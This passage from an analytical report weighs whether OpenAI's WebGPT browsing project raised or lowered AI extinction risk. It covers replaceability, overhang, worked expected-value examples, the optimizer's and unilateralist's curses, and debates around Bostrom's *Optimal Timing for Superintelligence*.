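WebGPT's expected harm also depends on how much extinction risk OpenAI adds in total. Suppose that everything OpenAI does adds one percentage point. A project responsible for 0.1% of that adds a thousandth of a percentage point, or 80,000 expected deaths. At 1% the figure is 800,000, and at 4.5% it is 3.6 million. If OpenAI adds only a tenth of a point, all three figures are ten times smaller. People who agree about WebGPT's share can therefore still disagree widely about its harm. Habryka thought OpenAI had done more than any other organisation to shorten timelines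 over the previous five years.

### Would somebody else have done it?

The more replaceable a project is, meaning that others would soon have done the same work anyway, the smaller its counterfactual effect. When he later defended his work on RLHF, Christiano argued that safety researchers should expect to have little effect on AI progress because there are few of them, they are not trying to speed AI up, and so many people already are that each additional person adds less. A former OpenAI employee who commented on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* said that a similar view was common, that the arrival of risky AI depends mostly on progress in hardware and in research outside OpenAI. The same commenter nonetheless thought that OpenAI had accelerated AI meaningfully and had not given this downside enough thought.

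Habryka complained that defenders of RLHF used replaceability selectively. They told him that it did little harm because others would have developed it anyway, but also that it did a lot of good because it might well not have happened without them. Christiano said he had always expected RLHF to happen sooner or later. He thought the value came from having it earlier, so that researchers could start on the next problem before the method mattered much commercially. His position is consistent, but it means that both the benefit and the harm have to come from the same early period.

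Conjecture, an alignment start-up, thought the case for replaceability was too optimistic. Its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) points out that few people work at the frontier of machine learning, and that before ChatGPT they faced little market pressure to find every useful idea. One example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about it for a few years before it became widely known and laboratories began training models to do it. This shows that a simple and useful technique can go unnoticed for years, though one example can't establish how often this happens.

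Conjecture also warned that small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher excused them in this way. The problem is worse when safety researchers are one another's replacements. Suppose two safety teams would finish the same system within a month of each other, and the first team with no interest in safety would finish two years later. Each safety team could truthfully say that cancelling its own project would delay the system by at most a month, but if both cancelled, the delay would be about two years.

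Habryka thought something like this had happened with RLHF. The only other laboratory he knew of with its own RLHF operation was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano said that John Schulman, an OpenAI researcher and WebGPT co-author, would have pursued RLHF or something equally good without him. But Schulman also cared about safety, and Habryka thought he might have held back if somebody had argued forcefully that the work would help commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka thought an RLHF team at a company that Christiano had not influenced would have been better evidence of replaceability.

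Christiano saw a more general difference behind these arguments. He tends to think that basic conditions, such as better hardware and obvious commercial demand, determine when a technology arrives. He thinks Habryka gives more weight to chance and individual decisions. Someone who shares Christiano's view will estimate much less harm from almost any single project than someone who shares Habryka's.

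### Facebook's earlier system

Facebook had connected a language model to a search engine before OpenAI announced WebGPT, so the argument from replaceability can be tested. In July 2021, five months before the WebGPT paper, Komeili, Shuster and Weston's *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* described a chatbot that generated its own search queries and used the results in its replies. The researchers were trying to fix some of the same faults as OpenAI, since chatbots' replies contain made-up facts and lack information about events after their training. Their chatbot did better with internet search than with no outside information, and better than one that retrieved text from a fixed store of documents.

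During the dispute, a commenter was surprised that the WebGPT paper did not cite Facebook's paper. The commenter argued that if OpenAI had been following another company, this was some evidence that WebGPT had not accelerated AI. Habryka had not known about Facebook's system, but he did not think it was comparable. As he understood it, Facebook had given its model some relevant documents, whereas WebGPT could start new searches and click on links. Another commenter pointed out that Facebook's model did write its own queries.

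Habryka then asked whether one model did everything. *Augmenting LLMs with Knowledge* (2023), a survey of such systems, describes two components. One reads the conversation and writes a query for Bing. The other reads the conversation with each document Bing returns, and writes the reply. Each needs its own training examples, which pair a conversation with a query for the first component and with a reply for the second. One commenter thought the division hardly mattered, because the system would behave in much the same way however many models it contained.

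Whether Facebook's work makes WebGPT replaceable depends on which part of WebGPT seems dangerous. If the danger is a language model searching the web at all, Facebook had already built one that did. *Augmenting LLMs with Knowledge* compares how Facebook's chatbot uses a search engine with how LaMDA, Google's conversational model, does, so three large companies were working on similar ideas at around the same time. But Habryka was worried about models choosing a series of actions and learning from people's approval. Facebook's chatbot learned to search and reply from human conversations in which one speaker could use the internet, and it did not move from page to page. It is therefore weak evidence of how soon someone else would have built the part he objected to.

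Being first to publish may also matter less than being noticed. Habryka guesses that an OpenAI researcher accelerates AI about 100 times as much as one at Facebook. If that's right, an earlier paper from Facebook would hardly reduce the effect of a similar one from OpenAI. Adept is an example of acceleration if its founders were copying WebGPT, but of replaceability if they would have built browsing models anyway.

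### Do early gains compound?

Conjecture also argued against dismissing small accelerations. It said that AI progress looks exponential until researchers exhaust a particular approach, so a small gain now becomes a large one later and could bring dangerous AI significantly sooner. The mathematics supports only part of this argument.

Suppose that an AI system's capability is a single number that doubles every year, and that a project raises it by 1%, from 100 to 101. After ten years the capability would have been about 102,400 without the project, and is about 103,400 with it. The gap has grown from one unit to about a thousand. But the time gained is

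log₂(1.01) × 365 days ≈ 5 days,

and it is still five days after ten years. A one-off gain on an exponential curve makes the gap in capability grow, but it brings every later milestone forward by the same amount.

The result is different if the project increases the rate of growth. If dangerous AI is ten years away and the project makes all progress 1% faster throughout, dangerous AI arrives about 36 days early. This could happen if an impressive result persuades investors to keep spending more, or draws in people who stay in the field. Conjecture's argument is therefore stronger for a project that brings more people and money into AI, as Habryka expected WebGPT to do, than for a technique that gives everyone a head start.

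### Overhang

Delaying a useful technique may also add risk by creating an overhang, which is unused potential in existing hardware or models that could later produce a sudden jump in capabilities. Christiano argued that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first but faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

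He made the same point about money. He would much rather the training run that produces transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because after a $1 billion run, companies can quickly spend far more and race ahead. He also expected most effective safety work to happen once people had systems close to being dangerous, so extra time before then would be worth less. He concluded that these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF, which still leaves some benefit.

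In OpenAI's early days, people there often argued that slower AI progress would create a hardware overhang, a buildup of computing power that somebody could then use all at once. In the discussion of *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, the former OpenAI employee thought with hindsight that this effect was real. It probably mattered more than all the extra research that the safety community of five years earlier would have done if AI had progressed more slowly. But the former employee thought acceleration did other harms that were larger still, including leaving the safety community less time to grow. So overhang can be a real reason to lower the estimate of harm from acceleration without being large enough to make acceleration good.

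Conjecture rejected the argument more completely. It saw no clear line between using up an overhang and discovering a new capability, because once a technique becomes known, labs build it into their next models. It also held that no one can say in advance which capabilities are safe in which model, since something harmless in GPT-3 may be harmful in GPT-4. For these reasons, Conjecture wanted overwhelming evidence before anyone advanced capabilities for the sake of alignment.

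It is also hard to apply the full discount for both overhang and replaceability, because both depend on when another team would have built a browsing model. If that had taken only a few months, cancelling WebGPT would have left little time for unused potential to build up. If it had taken years, the overhang might have been large, but WebGPT would not have been very replaceable. Someone who applies both discounts should use the same guess about timing for each.

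### A few days

Christiano later guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 made him one of the 100 people who accelerated AI most, though not one of the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. These two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

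Christiano acknowledged that four days is a large effect for one person. If 100 people each had the same effect, and their effects added up, they would account for about 30% of the progress in those years and bring powerful AI more than a year closer. The guess also covers a different body of work, so it should not be used as an estimate of WebGPT's effect.

He thought the strongest argument that safety-minded people had done harm was about their part in training language models, rather than RLHF itself. The two may be hard to separate. A later conversation among Anthropic's founders, several of whom had worked at OpenAI, seems to confirm that one reason for scaling up language models was to apply RLHF to them. If so, an estimate of RLHF's effect on timelines should include part of the effect of larger models.

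None of these figures was measured. A better estimate for WebGPT would need evidence about when an independent team would have built a similar browser, how many people changed their plans because of OpenAI's paper, and how much money went into their work as a result. The same uncertainty applies to other safety work. One commenter on the founders' conversation worried that tests and benchmarks meant to track dangerous capabilities might also be speeding up their development.

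Even if we could estimate the number of days well, we still wouldn't know how much each day matters. In the example at the start of this report, each lost month added 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk. At that rate, bringing dangerous AI forward by four days would cause about a million deaths in expectation. Christiano thought that even a week would not do major harm, and might even be beneficial, because so little work on reducing AI risk was being done each week in 2018.

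His answer depends on which week of safety work is lost. Suppose that 100 people were working on safety in 2018 and that 10,000 will be working on it just before dangerous AI arrives. If people join because AI has become more capable, then speeding up progress by a week in 2018 also makes them join a week sooner, and the field loses a week of work by 100 people. But if the field grows at a rate that doesn't depend on AI progress, because training researchers and passing laws take a fixed number of years, it loses a week of work by 10,000 people just before dangerous AI arrives.

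## Calculating the expected value, with a worked example

The estimates of harm and benefit can now go into a single sum. The change in extinction risk from a project is

change in risk = D + (A × H) + E − B.

- D is direct risk, the chance that the system itself wipes out humanity while its developers train or run it.
- A is acceleration, measured in years.
- H is the extinction risk that each year of acceleration adds.
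- E is the risk the project adds by steering the field, whether towards systems that are harder to align or towards giving models more access to the world.
- B is the safety benefit for a given arrival date.

A positive total means the project raises extinction risk. The break-even value of B, which makes the total zero, is D + (A × H) + E.

A, E and B are counterfactual effects, so they already account for replaceability. If someone estimates A at three days and then halves it because a rival would soon have built the same thing, they have probably counted the rival twice.

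The expected change in deaths is the change in extinction risk multiplied by the number of people now alive. With about 8 billion people, each one-in-100,000 increase in risk adds 80,000 expected deaths. If extinction is the only outcome that matters, this multiplication can't justify a project that raises the risk. Such a project could be justified if the calculation also includes other outcomes, such as diseases that advanced AI might cure.

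All these inputs are guesses, and some people think it pointless to calculate with them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the problem with the one facing the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, who also had no large statistical trials to draw on. It argues that people who manage risks often have to extract imprecise and contested probabilities from experts' judgements, because they have nothing better to use when they cannot avoid a choice. Doing nothing is also an option with consequences. This is a good reason to do the calculation, but not to trust the answer to within a factor of ten, and in the example below an error of a factor of two is enough to reverse the conclusion.

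### Three days and one percent

Suppose, for illustration, that a project like WebGPT brings dangerous AI forward by three days, that each year of acceleration adds 1% to extinction risk, and that D and E are both zero.

The three-day figure follows Christiano's guess about his earlier work at OpenAI, not about WebGPT. He also guessed that H is below 1%, so the example uses the top of his range. Setting D to zero is close to what both he and Habryka believed, but Habryka would have thought that setting E to zero was far too generous to the project.

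The cost is

A × H = (3 ÷ 365) × 1% ≈ 8.2 in 100,000.

For the benefit, suppose there is a 5% chance that the lesson is relevant to dangerous systems, a 10% chance that somebody uses it in time if it is, and a reduction in extinction risk of 1 percentage point if they do. Then

B = 5% × 10% × 1% = 5 in 100,000.

The project raises extinction risk by 3.2 in 100,000, or about 260,000 deaths in expectation, and it fails.

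If H is 0.5% instead of 1%, the added risk falls to 4.1 in 100,000. The project then passes by 0.9 in 100,000, which saves about 70,000 lives in expectation. If H is 1% but the acceleration is 30 days instead of three, the added risk is 82 in 100,000, about 16 times the benefit, and the project fails. The argument between Habryka and Christiano doesn't rule out the original version or either of these two.

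Expressing the benefit as time may help. At an H of 1%, a benefit of 5 in 100,000 offsets about 44 hours of acceleration. A research lead who would struggle to say whether B is 5 or 8 in 100,000 may still have a view on whether the project will speed up the rest of the industry by two days.

Multiplying the averages also assumes that A and H are unrelated. Suppose the team thinks two futures are equally likely. In a calm one, the project brings dangerous AI forward by one day and H is 0.2%. In a race between laboratories, the figures are five days and 1.8%. The averages are still three days and 1%, but the expected added risk is 12.6 in 100,000 instead of 8.2, because the larger acceleration happens in the future where each lost day adds more risk. A race could plausibly raise both A and H, so multiplying the averages probably underestimates the added risk.

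### What else the staff could do

A project that lowers extinction risk can still be a mistake if the same people could have lowered it further by doing something else. The project's opportunity cost is the benefit the team gives up by not choosing the best alternative. To justify approval, the project should therefore lower extinction risk, and by more than the best other use of the same staff and computers would.

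With H at 0.5%, the live-browsing project passes because it lowers the risk by 0.9 in 100,000. If the team instead studied references with a less capable system that used a saved collection of web pages, it would get three-fifths of the benefit but accelerate AI by only half a day. The benefit would lower the risk by 3 in 100,000 and the acceleration would raise it by about 0.7, for a net reduction of 2.3, more than twice that of live browsing. If H is 1%, the gap is wider, since live browsing raises the risk by 3.2 in 100,000 and the saved pages lower it by 1.6.

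The right comparison also depends on who is deciding. An engineer who can only choose whether to join the project should ask what its staff would do without it. If the company would move them to a product that adds 6 in 100,000 to the risk, then even the failing version of WebGPT is better, because it adds only 3.2. But the company can't use this argument, because it could cancel that product too. If it compared each project with the worst thing its staff might otherwise do, it would approve nearly any project.

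### Why the best-looking project is usually overestimated

Laboratories choose projects that look good, but a project may look good just because someone overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that, as a result, the options people choose turn out worse on average than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased.

Suppose a laboratory is choosing among three projects with the same true value. Its estimate of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one unit, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within one unit of the truth. Each estimate is right on average, but the laboratory picks the highest of the three, which is on average 0.85 units above the truth, according to *Optimizer's curse*, a reference entry that reproduces the calculation. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) puts the overestimate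 at about two units when there are 30 projects.

Real differences between the projects weaken the effect. If the true values are one unit apart, the laboratory picks the best project 73% of the time, and its expected disappointment is 0.54 units. The original paper reported 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. The disappointment nearly vanishes only when the projects are about three units apart.

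Considering projects one at a time doesn't avoid this problem. If a laboratory approves every project with a favourable estimate, it will approve some only because of errors in the estimates. If each project's true net value is zero and the errors are the same size as before, half the estimates will be favourable, and those will be about 0.8 units too high on average.

The remedy Smith and Winkler propose is to treat an estimate as noisy evidence and mix it with a prior estimate, which is what one would have expected from a project of this kind before studying it. If the errors and the true values both follow bell curves, the mixture is

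corrected estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior estimate,

where w = (spread of true values)² ÷ [(spread of true values)² + (spread of errors)²].

Suppose that projects of this kind lower extinction risk by 2 in 100,000 on average, apart from any acceleration. Suppose also that their true benefits have a standard deviation of 2, and so do the team's errors. Then w is one half, and the estimated benefit of 5 becomes

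(0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × 2) = 3.5 in 100,000.

The version that passed earlier had a cost of 4.1, so it now fails. If the prior is right, the laboratory doesn't need to apply a further penalty for the number of projects it compared.

The prior is hard to set because nobody has measured how much any safety project has lowered extinction risk. The prior also matters most when the estimates are least accurate. If the team's errors have a standard deviation of 4 instead of 2, its estimate gets only a fifth of the weight, and the corrected benefit is 2.6. The team should correct A in the same way, because underestimating how much a project will accelerate AI can also make it look good.

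### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the risk of a catastrophe has really calculated the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. The theory might be mistaken, the model might not fit the problem, or someone might have slipped in the arithmetic. The full probability is

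P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Some people feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at a conference in Oxford, put the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose there was a one-in-a-million chance that the argument for this number was flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was. The risk would then be about 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. That is still small, but it is at least 10²⁸ times the calculated figure, so we can learn almost nothing about the size of the risk from that figure.

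The same correction shows when a team can safely set D to zero. The argument that WebGPT could do little direct harm relied on the model's weakness and its limited browser. If this argument implies a risk of one in a billion, but has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in 10,000 if it is flawed, then D is about 0.01 in 100,000. That is 100 times the original figure but still far too small to matter beside an added risk of 8.2 in 100,000. For a much more capable model, a 5% chance of a flaw and a 1% risk if the argument is flawed would give a D of 50 in 100,000, which would outweigh everything else in the example.

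Acceleration is where the correction matters most for WebGPT. Go back to the version with H at 0.5%, before any allowance for the optimizer's curse. Suppose the team is 90% confident in its argument that the acceleration will be three days, but thinks it would be 60 days if the argument is wrong, perhaps because the system starts a craze among investors. The expected acceleration is

(0.9 × 3) + (0.1 × 60) = 8.7 days,

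and the cost rises from 4.1 to 11.9 in 100,000. A team that is nine-tenths sure of a favourable answer should therefore cancel the project.

The same correction applies to the benefit. If there is a 10% chance that the team has misunderstood the lesson and it is worth ten times as much, B rises from 5 to 9.5. That isn't quite enough to justify the project here, but it would be with slightly different numbers. Correcting only one side biases the analysis, toward rejecting projects if it is the costs and toward approving them if it is the benefits. A fair analysis covers how each argument might fail and what would follow, including the argument that acceleration is bad. For example, if delay mostly builds up an overhang, H could be close to zero or even negative.

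### If only people now alive count

The calculation so far leaves out the possible benefits of advanced AI. About 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to nearly 0.8% of the world's population each year. If a safe and extremely capable AI could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, developing it sooner would save people who would otherwise die before it arrived.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that advanced AI turns out well and prevents nearly all these deaths. It need not do so immediately. If the cures take ten years to reach everyone, having all of it happen three days sooner still prevents about three days' worth of deaths. For people now alive, the net cost of a year's acceleration is then

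1% − (0.78% × 90%) ≈ 0.3%.

Three days of acceleration now add 2.5 in 100,000 to the risk of extinction, instead of 8.2. That is less than the benefit of 5 in 100,000, so the project now passes, although it failed at the start. If H is 0.5%, acceleration lowers the net risk by about 0.2% a year, so the project would pass even if it taught nobody anything about safety.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long known for warning about extinction, has worked through this way of thinking in most detail. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if the only interests that count are those of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without it. If it kept everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Given a choice between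 launching now and never launching, a launch that kills everyone with probability x increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be about 33%.

Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk, because in practice people can wait while safety improves. In his simplest model, waiting another year is worthwhile roughly when it reduces the risk by more than the share of people who would die during that year and would otherwise have lived to benefit. This is the comparison between 1% and 0.7% in the example above. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. An early launch is favoured if progress is very fast, because the danger soon passes, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

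The answer depends on how people value distant years. Bostrom considers a discount rate of 3%, which makes each year of life worth about 3% less than the year before. In the choice between now and never, that rate lowers the limit from 97% to about 44%. He also notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Extra years seem to be worth less to someone who already expects many, and allowing for this makes longer delays worthwhile.

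Bostrom's most relevant result for a project like WebGPT is that, in many of his scenarios, it is best to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn much faster once they have the real system to test. If that is right, losing a week years in advance does less harm than losing a week just before deployment, and H for an early project should be low. Christiano has a similar view of when most useful safety work will happen. But this plan depends on someone being able to pause later. If an early project attracts more competitors who make a pause impossible, it does much more harm than it would by only advancing the date a few days.

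### Objections to counting only present people

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Suppose the future could contain 100 people for each person alive today, a small number if humanity lasts for thousands of years, and that each of them counts as much as someone alive today. In the example, the deaths prevented by earlier cures offset 70% of the harm from acceleration if we count only present people, but about 0.7% if we also count future people, so we are back to the original verdict. Bostrom leaves counting future people to later work, so his paper doesn't show that faster development is best overall.

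Counting only people now alive is also hard to defend. If AI kills everyone in 2040, it will kill children born after the decision to build it. Someone can reasonably doubt that we owe anything to people who will never exist, but these children will exist and will lose their lives just as their parents do. Including them increases the calculated loss from extinction without counting anyone who never exists.

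Habryka thinks it unreasonable to ignore future people, and has argued that doing so has alarming consequences. Someone might agree to slow AI only if each year of delay reduced extinction risk by more than 1%. Anyone who applied that rule consistently would accept a risk of up to 1% every year, which over a century would give humanity up to a 63% chance of extinction. One reply was that superintelligence is a single gamble, so nobody who survived it would face the same choice again. That seems right about AI, so the 63% isn't a forecast of what would happen under the rule. Habryka accepted, though, that the case for slowing down is much weaker for anyone who counts only present people.

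Other critics objected to the 97% limit. One compared it to killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for a very long time. A defender replied that the model shows only when life expectancy increases, not that the risk is acceptable. The defender is right about the model, but the critic's example is a good reason not to judge a gamble with everybody's life by average life expectancy alone. In his response, *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush towards superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy, since nobody controls the date and attempts to change it could backfire.

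How much people lose by waiting also depends on whether they have another way to live longer. Bostrom acknowledges that if medicine were about to cut age-related decline by 90% without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years. One critic complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. In his working paper, Bostrom writes that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would clearly raise people's life expectancy, but in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he calls this only plausible, which fits the evidence better.

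Self-interest can also affect B. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the total danger. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and a selfish developer refuses to launch it. A new technique reduces the chance to 15%, and the developer goes ahead. The world now faces a 15% risk, whereas without the technique the developer would not have launched the AI yet.

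### Which inputs decide the sign

Starting from the original example, any one of these changes would bring the project to break-even.

| Input | Value in the example | Value at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration (A) | 3 days | 1.8 days |
| Added risk per year of acceleration (H) | 1% | 0.61% |
| Chance that the lesson is relevant | 5% | 8.2% |
| Chance that somebody uses it in time, if relevant | 10% | 16% |
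| Reduction in extinction risk if used | 1 percentage point | 1.6 percentage points |
| Risk from steering the field (E) | 0 | −3.2 in 100,000 |

None of the first five changes is larger than the uncertainty in the number it alters. E would have to be negative, which means the project makes the field's direction safer. That is possible if Christiano is right about what laboratories would otherwise have built, but Habryka would have made E positive, and perhaps larger than the harm from acceleration.

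A person's overall pessimism about AI matters less than one might expect. Someone who thinks every danger is twice as large as in the example will double both H and the reduction in risk if the lesson is used, so the sign of the expected value stays the same. Two people can put extinction risk at 5% and 50% and still agree about a project, as long as they agree on how much of that risk the lesson would remove and how much a lost year would add.

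For WebGPT, D was probably too small to affect the answer. The sign of the expected value depends mainly on A, H and B, and also on E for anyone who shares Habryka's fears about the direction of the field. Whether future people count affects the sign by changing H, which drops from 1% to an effective 0.3% if the calculation leaves them out and includes AI's medical benefits. A perhaps has the widest range, since Habryka thought that one researcher could accelerate AI 100 times as much as another. It is therefore more useful for a team to find out whether A is three days or 30 than whether B is 4 or 6 in 100,000.

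## Whether a favourable calculation is enough to justify the project

Suppose the team has made every correction it can, and the project still lowers extinction risk by 1 in 100,000. That is 80,000 fewer deaths in expectation. The research lead could approve the project on that basis, or could decide that the figure is too small or too uncertain to act on.

The main reason to approve the project is that refusing it also leads to deaths in expectation. If the estimate is right, cancelling it does as much expected harm as approving another project that raises the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, though few people would blame anyone for cancelling. A laboratory that turned down 50 such projects out of caution would fail to save four million lives in expectation.

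Christiano complained that critics of this kind of work treat accelerating AI as simply forbidden and are overconfident in the numbers they offer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, similarly complains that parts of the AI safety community have been too purist about safety work that might accelerate AI, although he sees arguments on both sides.

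The calculation already includes any harm from acceleration, so someone who still rejects the project has to say what the calculation leaves out or why nobody should trust it.

### Should the case have to be overwhelming?

Conjecture doesn't trust a favourable calculation to justify such a project. It thinks a team should advance AI capabilities for the sake of alignment only if the case is overwhelming, and compares doing so with stealing. Most people accept that theft is occasionally necessary, but they want unusually good evidence from someone who claims that theirs was. Advancing capabilities attracts far more investment, prestige and publicity than alignment work does, so people will find arguments for it faster than arguments against it.

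A persuasive argument is weaker evidence that a project is good when bad projects often come with one too. Suppose half of all proposed projects are good, and 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones come with a persuasive argument. Hearing such an argument then raises the chance that a project is good from 50% to 75%. If strong incentives raise the bad projects' share from 30% to 80%, even an identical argument raises the chance only to about 53%.

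Correcting for the optimizer's curse doesn't solve this problem. The correction allows for random errors, whereas incentives push estimates in one direction, so a team could make the correction perfectly and still be too optimistic.

But Conjecture's standard is hard to apply because it's unclear how strong a case must be to count as overwhelming. The effects are also so hard to measure that almost every project would fail the standard, including those that would do a lot of good. The comparison with theft also counts one harm twice. Part of the reason for demanding so much evidence is that acceleration is bad, and the calculation already includes that harm.

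People with something to gain are still poor judges of their own projects. They can partly solve this problem by producing evidence that doesn't depend on their judgement. The planted-error test of WebGPT's references would provide such evidence for part of the benefit. A team has no such test for how much its project will excite investors, so it would do better to ask someone with nothing to gain from the project to estimate that.

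### Five laboratories and one optimist

Too many harmful projects would go ahead even if nobody were biased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers situations in which any one of several groups can act without the others' agreement. In 1859, for example, a grazier called Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia, partly for hunting. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

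In their model, every group wants only what is best for everyone, and each makes an honest estimate of the project's value. Some estimates are too high and others too low. Since any one group can make the project happen, whether it goes ahead depends on the most optimistic estimate.

Suppose five laboratories could each build the same browsing model, which would in fact raise extinction risk by 1 in 100,000. Their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 in 100,000. Each laboratory then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the project would lower the risk. The chance that at least one of them thinks so is

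1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 58%.

If only one laboratory could build the system, the expected loss would be about 13,000 lives. With five laboratories, it would be about 46,000, even though none of them would be more reckless or less accurate than the single laboratory.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which each group makes itself less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. They say the groups can do this by sharing their information and reasoning until they agree, by each discounting its own estimate, or by all accepting a collective decision even if they still disagree.

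To decide how much to discount its estimate, a laboratory should ask how good the project would look if it knew that all the others had considered it and declined, because its decision makes no difference if another laboratory will build the system anyway. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for acting when projects' true values vary around zero as widely as the errors in estimating them. With two groups, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above about 1. The same assumptions give a threshold of about 1.13 for five groups.

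These methods give very different results in the five-laboratory example, both for the harmful project and for a good one that would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000.

| How the laboratories decide | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| One of them decides for all five | 16% | 84% |
| Each acts only if its estimate is above 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
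| They take a majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

Even letting one laboratory decide for everyone removes most of the danger, almost regardless of which laboratory it is. Bostrom and colleagues suggest letting the tallest person in the group decide, though they acknowledge that groups are unlikely to adopt this rule. Discounting requires no communication, which makes it attractive to competitors who can't discuss their plans.

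Scientists have sometimes made such decisions collectively. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different sources, and they kept to this until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines the following year. But it isn't obvious who should vote. If only laboratories that can build a browsing model vote, those that thought browsing too dangerous to develop are left out. The project would affect everyone, but people outside those laboratories wouldn't have a vote either.

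The example probably exaggerates the problem for AI laboratories, because their errors are not independent. The laboratories read the same papers and hire from the same pool of people. If all five made exactly the same error, the harmful project would go ahead 16% of the time, as it would with one laboratory, but a vote would no longer help.

The discount also assumes that the other laboratories considered the project and rejected it. OpenAI couldn't infer that from the lack of other browsing models in 2021, because Facebook and Google were working on related systems and other laboratories may never have thought of training a model to browse. OpenAI needed to apply the full discount only for groups that had considered the idea and held back because they thought it was harmful.

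### Is the curse mostly good?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay written in reply, notes that some of history's most admired people, including Harriet Tubman and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, acted against the judgement of almost everyone around them. It argues that most people already conform too much, because societies punish dissent and better ways of doing things are hard to find. A general principle of conformity would add another obstacle. People who want somebody to stop should therefore point to a specific harm.

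Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, so a vote among them would have stopped him. They reply that we may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures. They also accept that the unilateralist's curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

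Whether it does good now depends on whether other pressures encourage or discourage acting alone. Ellsberg risked prison, which gave him a strong reason not to act. A laboratory that announces an impressive new system can expect money and attention, as Conjecture points out, and these incentives add to the curse. The essay is therefore a better defence of an employee who publicly criticises a laboratory than of a laboratory that releases a new capability. One commenter on the essay also argued that technology's effects are increasingly global and irreversible, which makes the good record of past dissenters less reassuring.

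### Are unpredictable effects usually harmful?

Joe Collman, who writes about alignment on the same forums, gives a reason for caution that applies however many laboratories there are. He argues that when we can't predict a project's effects, we should expect them to be harmful, because most of the ways the future could go may be bad for us, just as most ways of rearranging a working watch would break it.

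This is true if we are already aiming at the target. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving on its present course, but a future picked at random would have only a 10% chance. A project with a 1-in-100,000 chance of knocking us onto a random course would then raise extinction risk by

(1 ÷ 100,000) × (90% − 10%) = 0.8 in 100,000.

That is nearly enough to cancel the benefit of a project that otherwise lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. But if the present course gives humanity only a 10% chance, the same disturbance makes no difference, and if it gives us 5%, the disturbance helps. The argument is therefore weakest for people who are most pessimistic about AI, though they are probably the most inclined to make that argument.

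The 90% estimate of our chance of survival should already allow for the unpredictable long-term effects of what millions of people do every day. Because the future is already largely random, one more project with unpredictable effects may not change that chance on average. Cancelling the project would also have unpredictable effects, because its staff would do something else.

The argument counts against WebGPT in particular only if new capabilities disturb the world more than the team's other options would, and usually for the worse. They might, since a more capable model gives more people more ways to act and is hard to withdraw once others have copied it. But these are reasons to expect harm from acceleration or from steering the field, and a careful team will already have estimated both kinds of harm.

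People may be able to predict the general direction of a project's effects even when nobody can trace the particular ones. Christiano argued that safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed AI up. If so, a team is probably responsible for a much larger share of any safety progress than of any acceleration. This reasoning applies only to teams doing safety work, so it can't settle whether WebGPT was safety work.

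### Risks that people never agreed to

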